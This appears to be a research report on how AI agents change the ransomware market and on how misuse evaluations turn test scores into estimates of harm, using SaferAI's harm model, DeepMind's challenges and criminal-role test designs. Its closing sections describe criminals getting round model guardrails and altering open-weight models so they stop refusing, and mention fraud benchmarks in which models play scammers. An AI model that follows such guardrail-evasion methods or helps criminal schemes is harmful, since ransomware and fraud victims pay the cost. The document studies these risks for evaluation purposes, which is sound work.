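DragonForce lets affiliates use its infrastructure under their own brand. Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models* presents this as one of the arrangements operators introduced in 2025 to attract affiliates. ISACA thinks such white-label services have probably increased the number of new ransomware groups, because newcomers no longer have to build everything themselves. An affiliate can look independent while still paying an operator. AI agents could reduce what operators can charge for these services, but only if the agents can run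 the infrastructure as reliably as operators do.

### More brands with fewer victims each

If AI made it easier to work without a large operator, the market should split among more groups. The security company Check Point counts the victims that groups list on their leak sites. The last column below shows the average number of victims per group outside the ten largest.

| Quarter | Active brands | Victims listed | Top ten's share | Average victims per smaller brand |
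|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 85 | 1,592 | 56% | 9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | More than 70 | 2,122 | 71% | About 10 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 91 | 2,139 | 58% | 11 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 117 | 2,830 | 49% | 13 |

The figures for 2025 come from Check Point, and those for early 2026 from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and Positive Technologies' summary of it, *Ransomware ecosystem in Q1 2026* (2026). Check Point first counted 93 groups for the second quarter, in *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*, but used 91 in its next report. The latest figures are from Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026).

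Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of listed victims rose by about 690, and smaller brands accounted for roughly 545 of the increase. Forty-two brands listed victims for the first time. This fits both the forecast of wider entry and the possibility that affiliates are leaving large services to start small ones.

However, the top ten's share rose from 56% to 71% between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while AI models kept improving. If AI had been the main cause of the market breaking up, the large groups should not have regained so much of it. Two of them, Qilin and The Gentlemen, still dominate, and together listed a quarter of all victims in the third quarter of 2026.

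Counting new names can also overstate the number of new groups. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* that DeadLock published most of its victims in one batch in July, apparently from older attacks. Another new group, Orova, listed 35 victims in August and two in September. White-label brands also add to the count, even when DragonForce runs their servers.

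### Police action and falling payments

Police action can break up the market without any change in technology. When the authorities damage a large service, its affiliates keep their skills and look for another operator. LockBit has listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026, and researchers cited by Pogorelec suggest that affiliates who had moved to rivals did not want to return. The market also broke up in 2025 after two large groups, RansomHub and 8Base, disappeared. Their affiliates may then have gathered around Qilin and other large groups, which would help explain why the market became more concentrated in early 2026.

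Nord Security, quoted by Palmer, attributes the growth in 2026 to the market stabilising after police action had reduced attacks in 2025. But Check Point already counted 25% more victims in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, which fits this explanation poorly. Police action better explains why affiliates moved than why the number of victims rose.

Police action could raise or lower affiliates' share of revenue. An operator that has lost its servers may have to pay more to win affiliates back. But if police close several services at once, affiliates have fewer places to go and the remaining operators can offer less.

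Flare's *The Ransomware Franchise Wars* (2026) describes more competitors vying for a shrinking pool of money, and attributes operators' aggressive recruitment of affiliates to victims' refusal to pay. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80% of the incidents that Coveware handled ended without a ransom payment. The average payment fell by 45% from the previous quarter to about $1.03 million, while the median rose by 167% to $400,000. The typical paying victim therefore paid more, but very large payments were smaller or rarer.

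Affiliates can therefore receive a larger share and still earn less. Suppose every ransom is $1 million. At the 34% payment rate that Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2023, 100 attacks would bring in $34 million, and affiliates with an 80% share would keep $27.2 million. At a 20% payment rate, 100 attacks would bring in $20 million, and affiliates would keep $18 million even with a 90% share. Agents could make up the loss by letting affiliates attack more victims, but a larger share would not be evidence that this had happened.

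A better test would compare affiliates of one service over the same months, since they face the same police and similar victims. If agents give affiliates better alternatives to the service, affiliates who use agents well should get better terms than the others or leave more often. Aurora would suit this comparison because it negotiates each affiliate's share, but investigators would need to know who used an agent and who received each part of the money.

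There is less evidence that agents have strengthened operators. If agents could do the intrusions, an operator would need fewer affiliates and could offer them less. The Gentlemen instead took a 10% cut, half the usual 20%, to recruit more affiliates. The group's administrator carried out some attacks personally, but the chats do not show agents replacing affiliates.

### Who sells AI to criminals

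AI has also brought new sellers into the market who want a share of the proceeds. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) found 212 malicious services built on only eight language models. Most of these sellers added only a little to technology somebody else had built, so customers who could use the model directly had little reason to pay them.

Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly adopted mainstream, legitimate products instead of tools made for crime. But Singh reports that underground forums now sell AI tools for reconnaissance and making malware, with subscriptions and several tiers of features, and considers this market to be maturing. Skilled criminals can use ordinary AI products to do more themselves, while less skilled ones keep buying. Singh gives no sales figures, and an advertisement is weak evidence that anyone has bought the product.

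Resold accounts are the simplest product. The seller offers access to a commercial model at a discount, or sells it to people who cannot or will not open an account in their own name. Most customers will not pay more than the official price, and the risk that the account will be closed or the access is fake lowers the price further.

Sellers of modified models have to compete with free ones. Anyone can alter an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests, and others can then copy it. In The Gentlemen's chats, a member recommended an altered Chinese model to colleagues, and the administrator also preferred Chinese models for coding. Some members wanted to run an unrestricted model on their own machines to sort stolen data, but one admitted having no idea how. A seller could still charge to set up the machine and keep it running, much as people did for Zeus after its code became free.

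The best free alternative limits how much a seller can charge for an AI model. Suppose a paid model saves an affiliate $5,000 of work a month and a free one saves $4,800. The affiliate should pay at most the $200 difference each month for the paid model. The affiliate therefore keeps most of the gain unless the seller offers something that others cannot match.

Instructions for agents might be harder to match. An experienced intruder could write down how to plan an attack, check the agent's work and recover from common mistakes, and sell this to less experienced people. But the first buyer could resell the text, so its author might earn more by keeping it private and taking a share of each ransom.

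A ransomware service is well placed to offer affiliates an AI agent for a share of the proceeds, because it already supplies them with tools and collects a percentage. Aurora's core group seems to have moved in this direction when it passed AI technology to its associates. If the agent ran on the operator's servers, affiliates could use it without seeing its instructions, and would lose access if they left. The operator could then keep more of the gain than a forum seller who charges a monthly fee, at least until a rival offered an equally good agent.

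## How current evaluations turn test scores into estimates of harm

A misuse evaluation tests how far an AI model would help someone cause deliberate harm. For cybercrime, developers usually give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it solves. The score measures the model's ability on those tasks, but not how many more victims criminals would attack or how much those victims would lose. Most developers deal with this gap by choosing a level of ability in advance and adding safeguards when a model reaches it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report by the research organisation SaferAI, instead converts test scores into expected damage in dollars.

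### Safeguards above a threshold

Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters called the flag. A program can mark the answer because the model is very unlikely to guess the string.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks of developing it, whether or not the company plans to release it. A group of OpenAI's leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

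OpenAI's models climbed this scale quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. In August 2026, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for its next one. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) identifies that model as Astra, then unreleased. A week later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A scale with two levels soon stops distinguishing between models, because a better score cannot change the rating of a model already at the top.

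According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's companion paper on methods, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set capability thresholds, assign safeguards to each threshold and test their models against the thresholds. Both companies have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

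Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds measure only a source of risk. A developer that has not estimated the harm cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether that is enough. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Nobody can convert a score of 76% on a hacking test into a comparable figure.

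Thresholds are practical because a developer can act on them before anyone has a reliable estimate of the damage. OpenAI's framework also calls for judging how likely severe harm would be in actual use, so decisions need not rest on scores alone. But a hacking score is weak evidence of who would gain from the model. A model might score well because it can exploit difficult software flaws, which would mostly help people who already know what to do once they are inside a network. Another might score lower but be very good at guiding a beginner through an easy attack. The second could bring in more new attackers without reaching the threshold.

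### Google DeepMind's search for expensive steps

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, proposed choosing tests according to what attacks cost. They argue that AI is most dangerous where it makes a slow or difficult part of an attack cheap. For example, finding a previously unknown software flaw can take specialists months. If a model did most of that work, many more attackers could afford to find such flaws.

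Google's threat intelligence staff had recorded more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The team at Google DeepMind combined these records with incident databases, security companies' reports and expert advice to choose seven typical kinds of attack. SaferAI lists them as phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, SQL injection (tricking a website's database into running the attacker's commands), attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws, and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page).

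They then divided each attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. They considered how much time, labour and knowledge each stage usually takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Murray and colleagues report that a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the whole attack's resources. This definition is looser than the one used so far, because several stages can each take 10% of the resources without any of them limiting how many attacks a group completes.

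The team worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges aimed at the expensive stages. New challenges matter because a model may have seen the answers to public ones during training. The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands in each attempt.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial, to check that the model follows instructions | 2 | 2 |
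| Easy | 8 | 6 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 0 |

Gemini solved 12 of the 50 challenges and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. It did best at avoiding detection and related skills, where it solved 40% of the challenges, and worst at exploiting software flaws, where it solved about 6%. Small errors in commands often spoiled long tasks, and the model tended to fall back on generic strategies or try slight variations of one that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor give significant help with a high-impact one.

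That conclusion is now out of date. By early 2026, an agent running Anthropic's models could solve every challenge in RAND's trial, and by August OpenAI could not rule out its highest level of concern. These tests were different from Google DeepMind's 50 challenges, but the results leave little doubt that leading models are now far more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The method has remained more useful than the results, partly because it led the team to test skills other evaluations had neglected, such as staying hidden after a break-in. But it has two limits as a guide to cybercrime for profit. First, the team relied partly on how "advanced persistent threats" had used AI to judge which attacks were likely. These are well-resourced hacking groups, often working for governments, and their priorities may differ from those of a ransomware affiliate. Second, the challenges stop at copying or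 encrypting data, so they leave out negotiation and cash-out.

The published results are also mostly success rates. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to measure how much time, effort and expertise a model saves, and combine the savings into a single score. But a 40% success rate does not measure the hours an attacker would save, because the attacker might already have a free tool that works every time.

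### The harm equation

SaferAI goes a step further and estimates what attacks cost their victims. It calculates the expected damage from one kind of attack in a year as:

harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The attackers make 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the victims lose $10 million. The table shows how different effects of AI would change the total.

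| Change | Attempts | Successes | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | $10 million |
| 100 novices join, with 10 attempts each and a 1% success rate | 2,000 | 60 | $12 million |
| The original attackers' success rate rises to 6% | 1,000 | 60 | $12 million |
| The original attackers make twice as many attempts | 2,000 | 100 | $20 million |

The novices double the number of attackers but add only $2 million of damage. The original attackers add $10 million by working twice as fast, and it would take 500 such novices to add as much. But if a more capable agent gave the novices a 5% success rate too, 100 of them would add $10 million.

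The example also shows that an average success rate can mislead when the group of attackers changes. Someone who doubled the number of attackers to include the novices but kept the success rate at 5% would predict total damage of $20 million instead of $12 million. The equation gives the right answer only with the enlarged group's average success rate of 3%, or with a separate calculation for each group.

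Because the equation multiplies its terms, a 10% rise in any of them raises harm by 10%, unless a group's capacity limits the increase.

### Nine kinds of attack

SaferAI applied the equation to nine scenarios. It graded the attackers on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the best units of the most capable states.

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing and invoice fraud |
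| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using purchased logins; stealing logins to sell as an initial access broker |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against smaller companies; ransomware against large companies |
| Leading state hacking organisation | Sabotage of a smaller electricity supplier; sabotage of a larger one |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage |

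For each scenario, SaferAI first estimated the harm attackers would do without useful AI. It divided the attack into stages and assumed that the attacker had to succeed at every one. The overall chance of success is then the product of the chances of succeeding at each stage given success at the one before.

The researchers then asked how AI of different abilities would change each number. They measured ability with two sets of tasks. Cybench contains about 40 capture-the-flag challenges, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that earned rewards for the people who reported them. For instance, the researchers would tell an expert that an AI could solve a particular task and all the easier ones, and the expert would then estimate how often an attacker with that AI would get into a company.

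Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for ransomware against smaller companies. They first worked alone, then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert estimated ten numbers at five levels of AI ability, and gave a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. This took so long that SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios, telling it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender.

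### Ransomware against smaller companies

The ransomware scenario concerns groups of about ten people who work as affiliates and attack companies with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10–50 million. They get in through an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing system, steal data and encrypt the company's files.

There are no direct counts of such groups, so SaferAI estimated their number. It assumed that the main ransomware services had about 700 affiliates in total, 200 of them ten-person groups. It estimated that 40% of these groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the remainder got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which SaferAI rounded to ten. With lower or higher assumed values, the number could be anywhere from one to 40.

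SaferAI estimated the number of attempts partly from the labour they require. Half of all attempts might fail after a day's work, a quarter might fail after five days, and the last quarter might take ten days, for an average of just over four. SaferAI rounded this up to five days, a working week, and assumed that six people in each group worked on attacks, so a group could make six attempts a week. It halved this to allow for delays and poor coordination, which gave a limit of about 150 attempts a year. Other methods gave 350 and 400, and SaferAI settled on 200. An agent that halved the labour in each attempt would double the limit of 150 without making each attempt more likely to succeed.

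Each attempt has to get through nine stages that can fail. Four of them have a most likely chance of success of 85% or 90%: mapping the network, collecting data, keeping control of the intrusion from outside and copying the data out. The table gives the chances for the other five, together with the language model's estimates of how AI would change them.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of 2025 | With AI that can solve every benchmark task |
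|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |

Without AI, an attempt has a 6.4% chance of succeeding at all nine stages. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would therefore succeed 128 times. SaferAI put the average damage per success at about $0.8 million, so total damage is roughly $102 million a year.

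Small improvements at several stages add up. No stage in the table improves by more than 17 percentage points, but when the most likely values are multiplied together, the overall chance of success rises from 6.4% to about 10% with the AI of 2025 and 13% with the stronger AI. An agent that always broke in but helped at no other stage would raise it to just under 11%. A test of break-ins alone could therefore miss much of the effect.

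Most of the money lost in a cyberattack does not go to the criminals. An average successful attack causes $815,000 in losses, of which $650,000 is the cost of recovery, including lost business. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay about $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. Separating losses from criminal income matters for judging who gains from AI, because a clumsy novice who destroys a company's data can cause most of the damage without earning anything.

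SaferAI checked the result against the limited public information. Each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible for skilled criminals. If everyone working as an affiliate earned at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

The check supports the total better than it supports the individual numbers. In one case, SaferAI estimated the number of attempts by dividing three or four successes per person a year by an assumed success rate of 10%, which gives about 350 attempts a year for a group of ten. If the true rate were 5%, the same successes would imply 700 attempts. Successful attacks are much easier to see than failed ones, so researchers may know roughly how many attacks succeed without knowing how many were attempted. They then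 cannot be sure whether AI is leading criminals to attempt more attacks or to succeed more often.

### How much AI adds

To combine the estimates, SaferAI drew a random value from the range around each one, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. With the language model's estimates for the best AI of 2025, the most likely yearly damage from ransomware against smaller companies was about $103 million. With AI that could solve every benchmark task, it was $196 million. For the 2025 AI, 90% of the results lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion, and for the stronger AI, between $30 million and $2.9 billion. These totals are not comparable with the $102 million for attackers without AI, because that figure was calculated by multiplying single values.

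The human experts estimated a much larger increase in damage from AI in this scenario than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their estimates of the chance of success at each stage differed from the model's by less than 6% on average, but the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

The experts also disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as they considered more capable AI. This is partly because a chance of success cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the reasons they gave show that they also disagreed about how the criminal market works.

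Some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new affiliates, because the hardest part of becoming one is being accepted by a ransomware service. LockBit, for example, once asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code and work without a service. The sceptics replied that victims take a known name more seriously. Some experts also expected AI to allow more attempts by saving the hours that groups spend finding and exploiting flaws. Others wondered whether groups would want to attack more often, since that might attract police attention.

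AI could add much less damage than a rise in the groups' average chance of success suggests. One argument for expecting that rise was that AI would help the weaker groups most. But those groups may carry out fewer attacks, and operators may give only their best affiliates access to well-defended companies.

Experts also found it hard to say whether an AI that was good at hacking would be good at extortion. Some thought it could find more damaging material in the stolen data or write more persuasively in English. Others said payment depends on the victim's policy and professional negotiators would outmatch the AI. Neither benchmark tests negotiation. SaferAI linked the extortion step to Cybench because that benchmark includes code-breaking tasks, which may indicate the quality of the encryption. It acknowledged that the fit was poor.

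### Low- and high-skilled attackers

SaferAI found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low- or high-level attackers more. The best AI of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase, because the language model predicted that AI would help write personalised messages and research their recipients. No single term in the equation explained most of the increase across scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

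In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. The language model reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. That is possible, but part of the fall came from the way the model expressed its uncertainty. SaferAI calculated the average of an uncertain quantity as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

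Suppose the most likely damage from an attack is $1 million, with a range from $0.5 million to $10 million. The average is about $2.4 million. If the language model keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to $0.5–2 million, the average drops to about $1.1 million. Expected damage more than halves, although nobody has given a reason to expect less harm from attacks. SaferAI found that its language model often narrowed ranges in this way.

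The two ransomware scenarios use the same kind of attacker against companies of different sizes. In the estimates, AI led more groups to attack smaller companies and sharply increased their successes, but attacks on large companies changed little. SaferAI therefore found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware groups move to larger victims. This is weak evidence that they won't, since the estimates for large companies came only from the language model.

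SaferAI's finding on skill is also weaker than it appears, because each level of attacker commits a different crime. Amateurs send fraudulent invoices, while the best state units steal weapons designs. If AI helps more with invoices, this may be because language models are good at writing emails, whatever the sender's skill. To compare novices with experts, SaferAI would have needed both to attempt the same attack, as RAND's participants did. Its ransomware scenarios include only professional groups, not novices.

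### From a 2025 score to a 2026 estimate

The phrase "the best AI of 2025" involves some rough conversions. The top system on BountyBench, a version of OpenAI's o3, found five of the flaws. In SaferAI's ranking of the tasks by difficulty, these five were at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The first 14 positions add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so SaferAI treated the system as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system had actually failed the two easiest tasks and solved three much harder ones. Experts who imagined an AI limited to easy tasks may have underestimated how much the actual system could help an attacker.

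The scores are out of date. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% in late 2025. On BountyBench, o3 scored 12.5%, and SaferAI noted even then that the public ranking lacked newer models. Models have improved so much since then that the estimates for AI that can solve every task are probably the better guide to attackers at the end of 2026. But those estimates were guesses about a future system, and the human experts were least sure about them.

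A benchmark also stops being useful once models can solve all of its tasks, because a later model may be much more helpful to criminals and still get the same score. SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because models still failed many of their tasks. As models solve more of them, SaferAI will need to find harder benchmarks and ask experts for new judgements to keep its estimates current.

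SaferAI assumed that attackers could use everything an AI model can do, because determined users still get past guardrails. It also did not account for defenders using AI to improve their security. Guardrails and better defences could both make the harm lower than estimated. SaferAI warns against using its exact figures to make decisions. The figures are more useful for finding out why experts disagree and for making predictions that can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if researchers calculate that damage will rise tenfold and no such rise appears, they know they have to revise the calculation.

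### Why nobody knows the total

Checking a prediction like that requires a reliable figure for the damage cybercrime does now, and there isn't one. SaferAI puts the damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the article it cites has a headline figure of $1.2–1.5 trillion for 2025. If AI added $100 billion in damage, the increase would be smaller than the gap between these estimates.

Attack counts differ partly because people count different things as an attack. A source that SaferAI consulted reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be more than 160,000 attempts, or about 450 a day, for each of the roughly 3,000 people SaferAI assumed were working as affiliates. The source probably counted every malicious email or automated scan. SaferAI counted only attempts to exploit a flaw in a chosen company's system, which gave 200 a year for a group of ten.

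Victim surveys can also distort loss estimates. Sophos asked companies about their most significant ransomware attack, which probably makes the average attack look more expensive than it is. More than half of the victims in its survey had paid a ransom, compared with about 30% in figures from Coveware and Chainalysis. A few huge losses can also pull an average far above the median. Among companies of the size SaferAI studied, the average ransom demand in one Sophos survey was $1.7 million, while the median was $330,000. SaferAI used the ratio of those two numbers to turn a later figure of about $106,000 into an average payment of $550,000. If it had used the $106,000 directly, the ransom part of its damage estimate would have been about a fifth as large.

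The same problem gets worse when researchers scale a survey up to a whole economy. Suppose one of 1,000 surveyed companies reports a loss of $50 million. That answer adds $50,000 to the average loss. If there are a million similar companies, it adds $50 billion to the national estimate, whether the loss was typical, a freak event or a typing error.

Losses also change quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. In Sophos' surveys, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack, across companies of all sizes, fell from about $2.8 million in 2024 to $1.5 million in 2025. If AI had made attacks 20% more damaging that year, the fall would have hidden the increase.

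Adding up SaferAI's nine scenarios would not give a total for cybercrime, because they cover only narrow slices of it and many more would be needed. The division of labour among criminals also complicates the sum, because much of the harm from an access broker's work happens only after somebody else has used the stolen login. SaferAI studied the broker's own work in detail but estimated the later damage only roughly, and it suggests linking the broker's scenario to one for ransomware. Without such a link, an analyst who added the two together could count the same ransom twice, once for the broker who sold the access and once for the affiliate who used it.

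## What tests built around criminal roles would measure

Someone who cannot break into a company's network can pay a broker who already has. Tests of AI misuse usually leave out this option. RAND's trial, for example, compared volunteers who had AI with volunteers who did not, rather than with people who could hire a specialist. If offenders can buy a service cheaply, an AI agent that does the same job adds less to crime than such a comparison suggests.

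### Measuring AI against the price of a service

The average price of access to a company network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the cybercrime prevention firm Darkweb IQ reported by the cybersecurity news site The Record.

Suppose each attempt to break in with an agent costs a novice $250 in fees and time, and half of the attempts work. Each working access then costs $500 on average. The novice could instead spend $60 worth of time looking for a seller, pay the market price and accept a one-in-five chance of being cheated.

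| Cost of one working access | At the 2023 price | At the 2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from a broker | $1,825 | $624 |
| Using the agent | $500 | $500 |
| Saving from the agent | $1,325 | $124 |

A test that compared this novice with one working alone would show that AI raised the success rate from almost zero to 50%, regardless of the price of access that year. But measured against the market price of access, the agent's benefit fell by about 90% between 2023 and 2026.

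The result also depends on the quality of the access brokers sell. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in price to an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. If only one in four of the cheap accesses were usable, each usable one would cost about $2,500. The agent would then save almost $2,000, provided that everything it found was usable.

Some brokers sell much more than initial entry to a network. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers sales threads on five forums in the second half of 2025. Of the threads that stated the level of access, 32% offered administrator rights over a whole network and 43% offered an ordinary user's account. A buyer of administrator rights can skip much of the intrusion, so a test should compare the cost of using an agent to gain a given level of access with the price of buying that same level.

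Even free access to victims' networks would save ransomware groups little. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers, while victims paid about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, according to its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. The traced payments equal less than 2% of the ransoms, although Chainalysis expects to identify more of the brokers' accounts. An agent could still increase crime by breaking into companies to which nobody was selling access.

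The right baseline also depends on who the offender is. RAMP, one of the forums Rapid7 studied, admits people only by invitation, so a newcomer cannot buy there the way an established affiliate can. Van Wegberg and colleagues could not find negotiation on sale in anonymous markets, so for that task the alternative to an agent is an employee or the affiliate's own time.

Researchers could simulate the criminal market in a trial without buying anything from criminals. One group would get AI, another would get a budget and a list of services at market prices, and a third would get both. The list might include a working login to the practice network, and some purchases would deliver nothing, as happens on criminal forums. The group with both matters most, because a real offender might buy access and use an agent for the rest of the attack.

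### The roles that hacking tasks leave out

Developers mostly test whether models can break into systems and write code. A model that sorted stolen documents quickly or bargained well with victims could help a ransomware group a great deal without scoring higher on these tests.

Developers' safety policies have a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists its members' thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. Most concern sophisticated attacks by unskilled people, the discovery of unknown software flaws, or attacks that run without human help. Meta's policy is an exception because it includes a threshold for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams.

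Researchers have begun to fill the gap in testing persuasion. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) describes 18,648 simulated conversations between a model playing a scammer and a model playing the victim, across ten invented kinds of fraud. The scammer became more manipulative as each conversation went on, while the victim reasoned privately about warning signs. The conversations followed patterns of persuasion known from research on social engineering.

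In November, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) introduced a test of whether models will run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace. The seller takes payment for something the buyer will never receive, and models again play both roles. Because the seller's instructions describe the scam plainly, the test measures a model's willingness to commit fraud as well as its skill.

*AgentPhishing* (2026) treats AI agents as possible victims. It tests whether agents that handle email recognise deceptive messages and whether they carry out harmful requests. The results could help companies that let agents answer their email, but do not show how much a model would help an attacker.

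These tests still don't closely resemble ransom negotiation. A marketplace scammer has to hide the crime, while a ransomware negotiator has to make both a threat and a promise believable to a victim who already knows about it. Simulated victims may also be more gullible or more suspicious than people. A better test would have professional ransom negotiators play the victim against both models and human opponents, then compare the settlements.

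The three benchmarks also leave out data review and coordination, which researchers could test quite safely. To test data review, they could hide a few dozen sensitive documents among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones in an invented company's files, then time people searching for them with and without a model. They would also need to count the documents the model misread. To test coordination, they could have an agent manage the records of 20 simulated cases while they introduced ordinary problems, such as an unpaid server bill or an unanswered message.

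### Whom to simulate

The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers' thresholds focus mainly on unskilled attackers and generally do not cover highly skilled, well-resourced ones. A test designed around novices would miss most of what an agent does for an affiliate who already knows how to attack but can watch only a few networks at once. An operator who wants to replace staff has different needs from both, because the work goes on for months.

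| Person simulated | Task | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Carry out a simple practice crime over several weeks, from choosing a target to receiving payment | Similar people with free scripts and a budget for services | Share who earn more than they spend; damage caused by those who fail |
| Skilled affiliate | Attack many practice networks at once while defenders watch | The same person with their usual tools | Attacks completed per week; hours of supervision per attack |
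| Operator replacing staff | Run support for a simulated ransomware service for a month, including data review, negotiation and repairs | A paid team doing the same work | Cost per case handled; cases lost through mistakes or delays |

A trial can miss an effect on novices that would matter across a large population. Suppose AI raises the share of would-be offenders who complete an attack from 0.1% to 1%. In a trial with 100 people in each group, researchers would expect at most one success in either group, and could not tell whether AI had helped. Among 50,000 would-be offenders, the same change would raise the number who succeed from 50 to 500. Researchers therefore need to measure each stage of an attack as well as the final outcome, and estimate how many people would try. The Frontier Model Forum lists this cumulative uplift across many novices among the questions its members have not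 settled.

A success rate can be a misleading measure of how much agents help a skilled affiliate. An affiliate who attacks two networks a week by hand and succeeds 60% of the time averages 1.2 successful attacks a week. With agents, the same affiliate might attack ten networks a week and succeed 30% of the time, which makes three successful attacks. A test on a single network would show that the agents halved the success rate, but not that they more than doubled the number of victims. If the affiliate could negotiate with only two victims a week, however, they could finish no more than two attacks a week.

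Hours of supervision matter because they limit how many attacks one person can run. The card thief typed only a few instructions per session, while the affiliate of INC and The Gentlemen reviewed every step. One person could therefore commit far more crime with one agent than with another that has the same success rate.

Saved wages would be a poor measure for an operator. If agents had replaced 40 of Conti's staff at about $1,800 a month each, the group would have saved $72,000 a month. That is about 0.5% of its income in 2021, which averaged $15 million a month by Chainalysis's estimate. Preventing one lost ransom could be worth more, so the test should count mistakes and delays.

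Researchers cannot recruit ransomware affiliates, but they could recruit professional penetration testers, who have similar technical skills. The testers would be an imperfect substitute because they normally work with the client's permission and do not have to collect a ransom or avoid arrest.

### What refusals achieve

Which safeguards would help most depends on who gains from AI agents. If novices gain most, refusing obviously harmful requests could prevent many attacks. If affiliates gain by running many attacks at once, developers might do better to look for user accounts working on the networks of many unrelated organisations. Misuse is hardest to detect in data review, because a request to summarise a company's financial records looks the same whether an auditor or an extortionist sends it.

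Refusals already slow users down, as they did in RAND's trial. Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one query, and that 40% of those people, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. Someone who is only curious about crime might give up sooner than the participants did.

Hughes and colleagues found from forum posts that guardrails made AI models harder and more costly to misuse. Since late 2024, forum members had found it increasingly hard to get round the guardrails of mainstream models, and the methods they shared usually worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues argue that a lasting criminal business is difficult to build on such methods, although guardrails cannot deter motivated attackers.

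The short life of these methods matters because one skilled person can sell a method to many others. Suppose finding a method takes $2,000 worth of work and the seller has 100 customers, so each has to pay at least $20. A customer pays that once a year if the method lasts a year, but about $1,040 a year if the seller has to replace it every week. Guardrails can therefore price out casual users even if everyone can eventually get round them. An affiliate who earns hundreds of thousands of dollars from one ransom would barely notice the expense.

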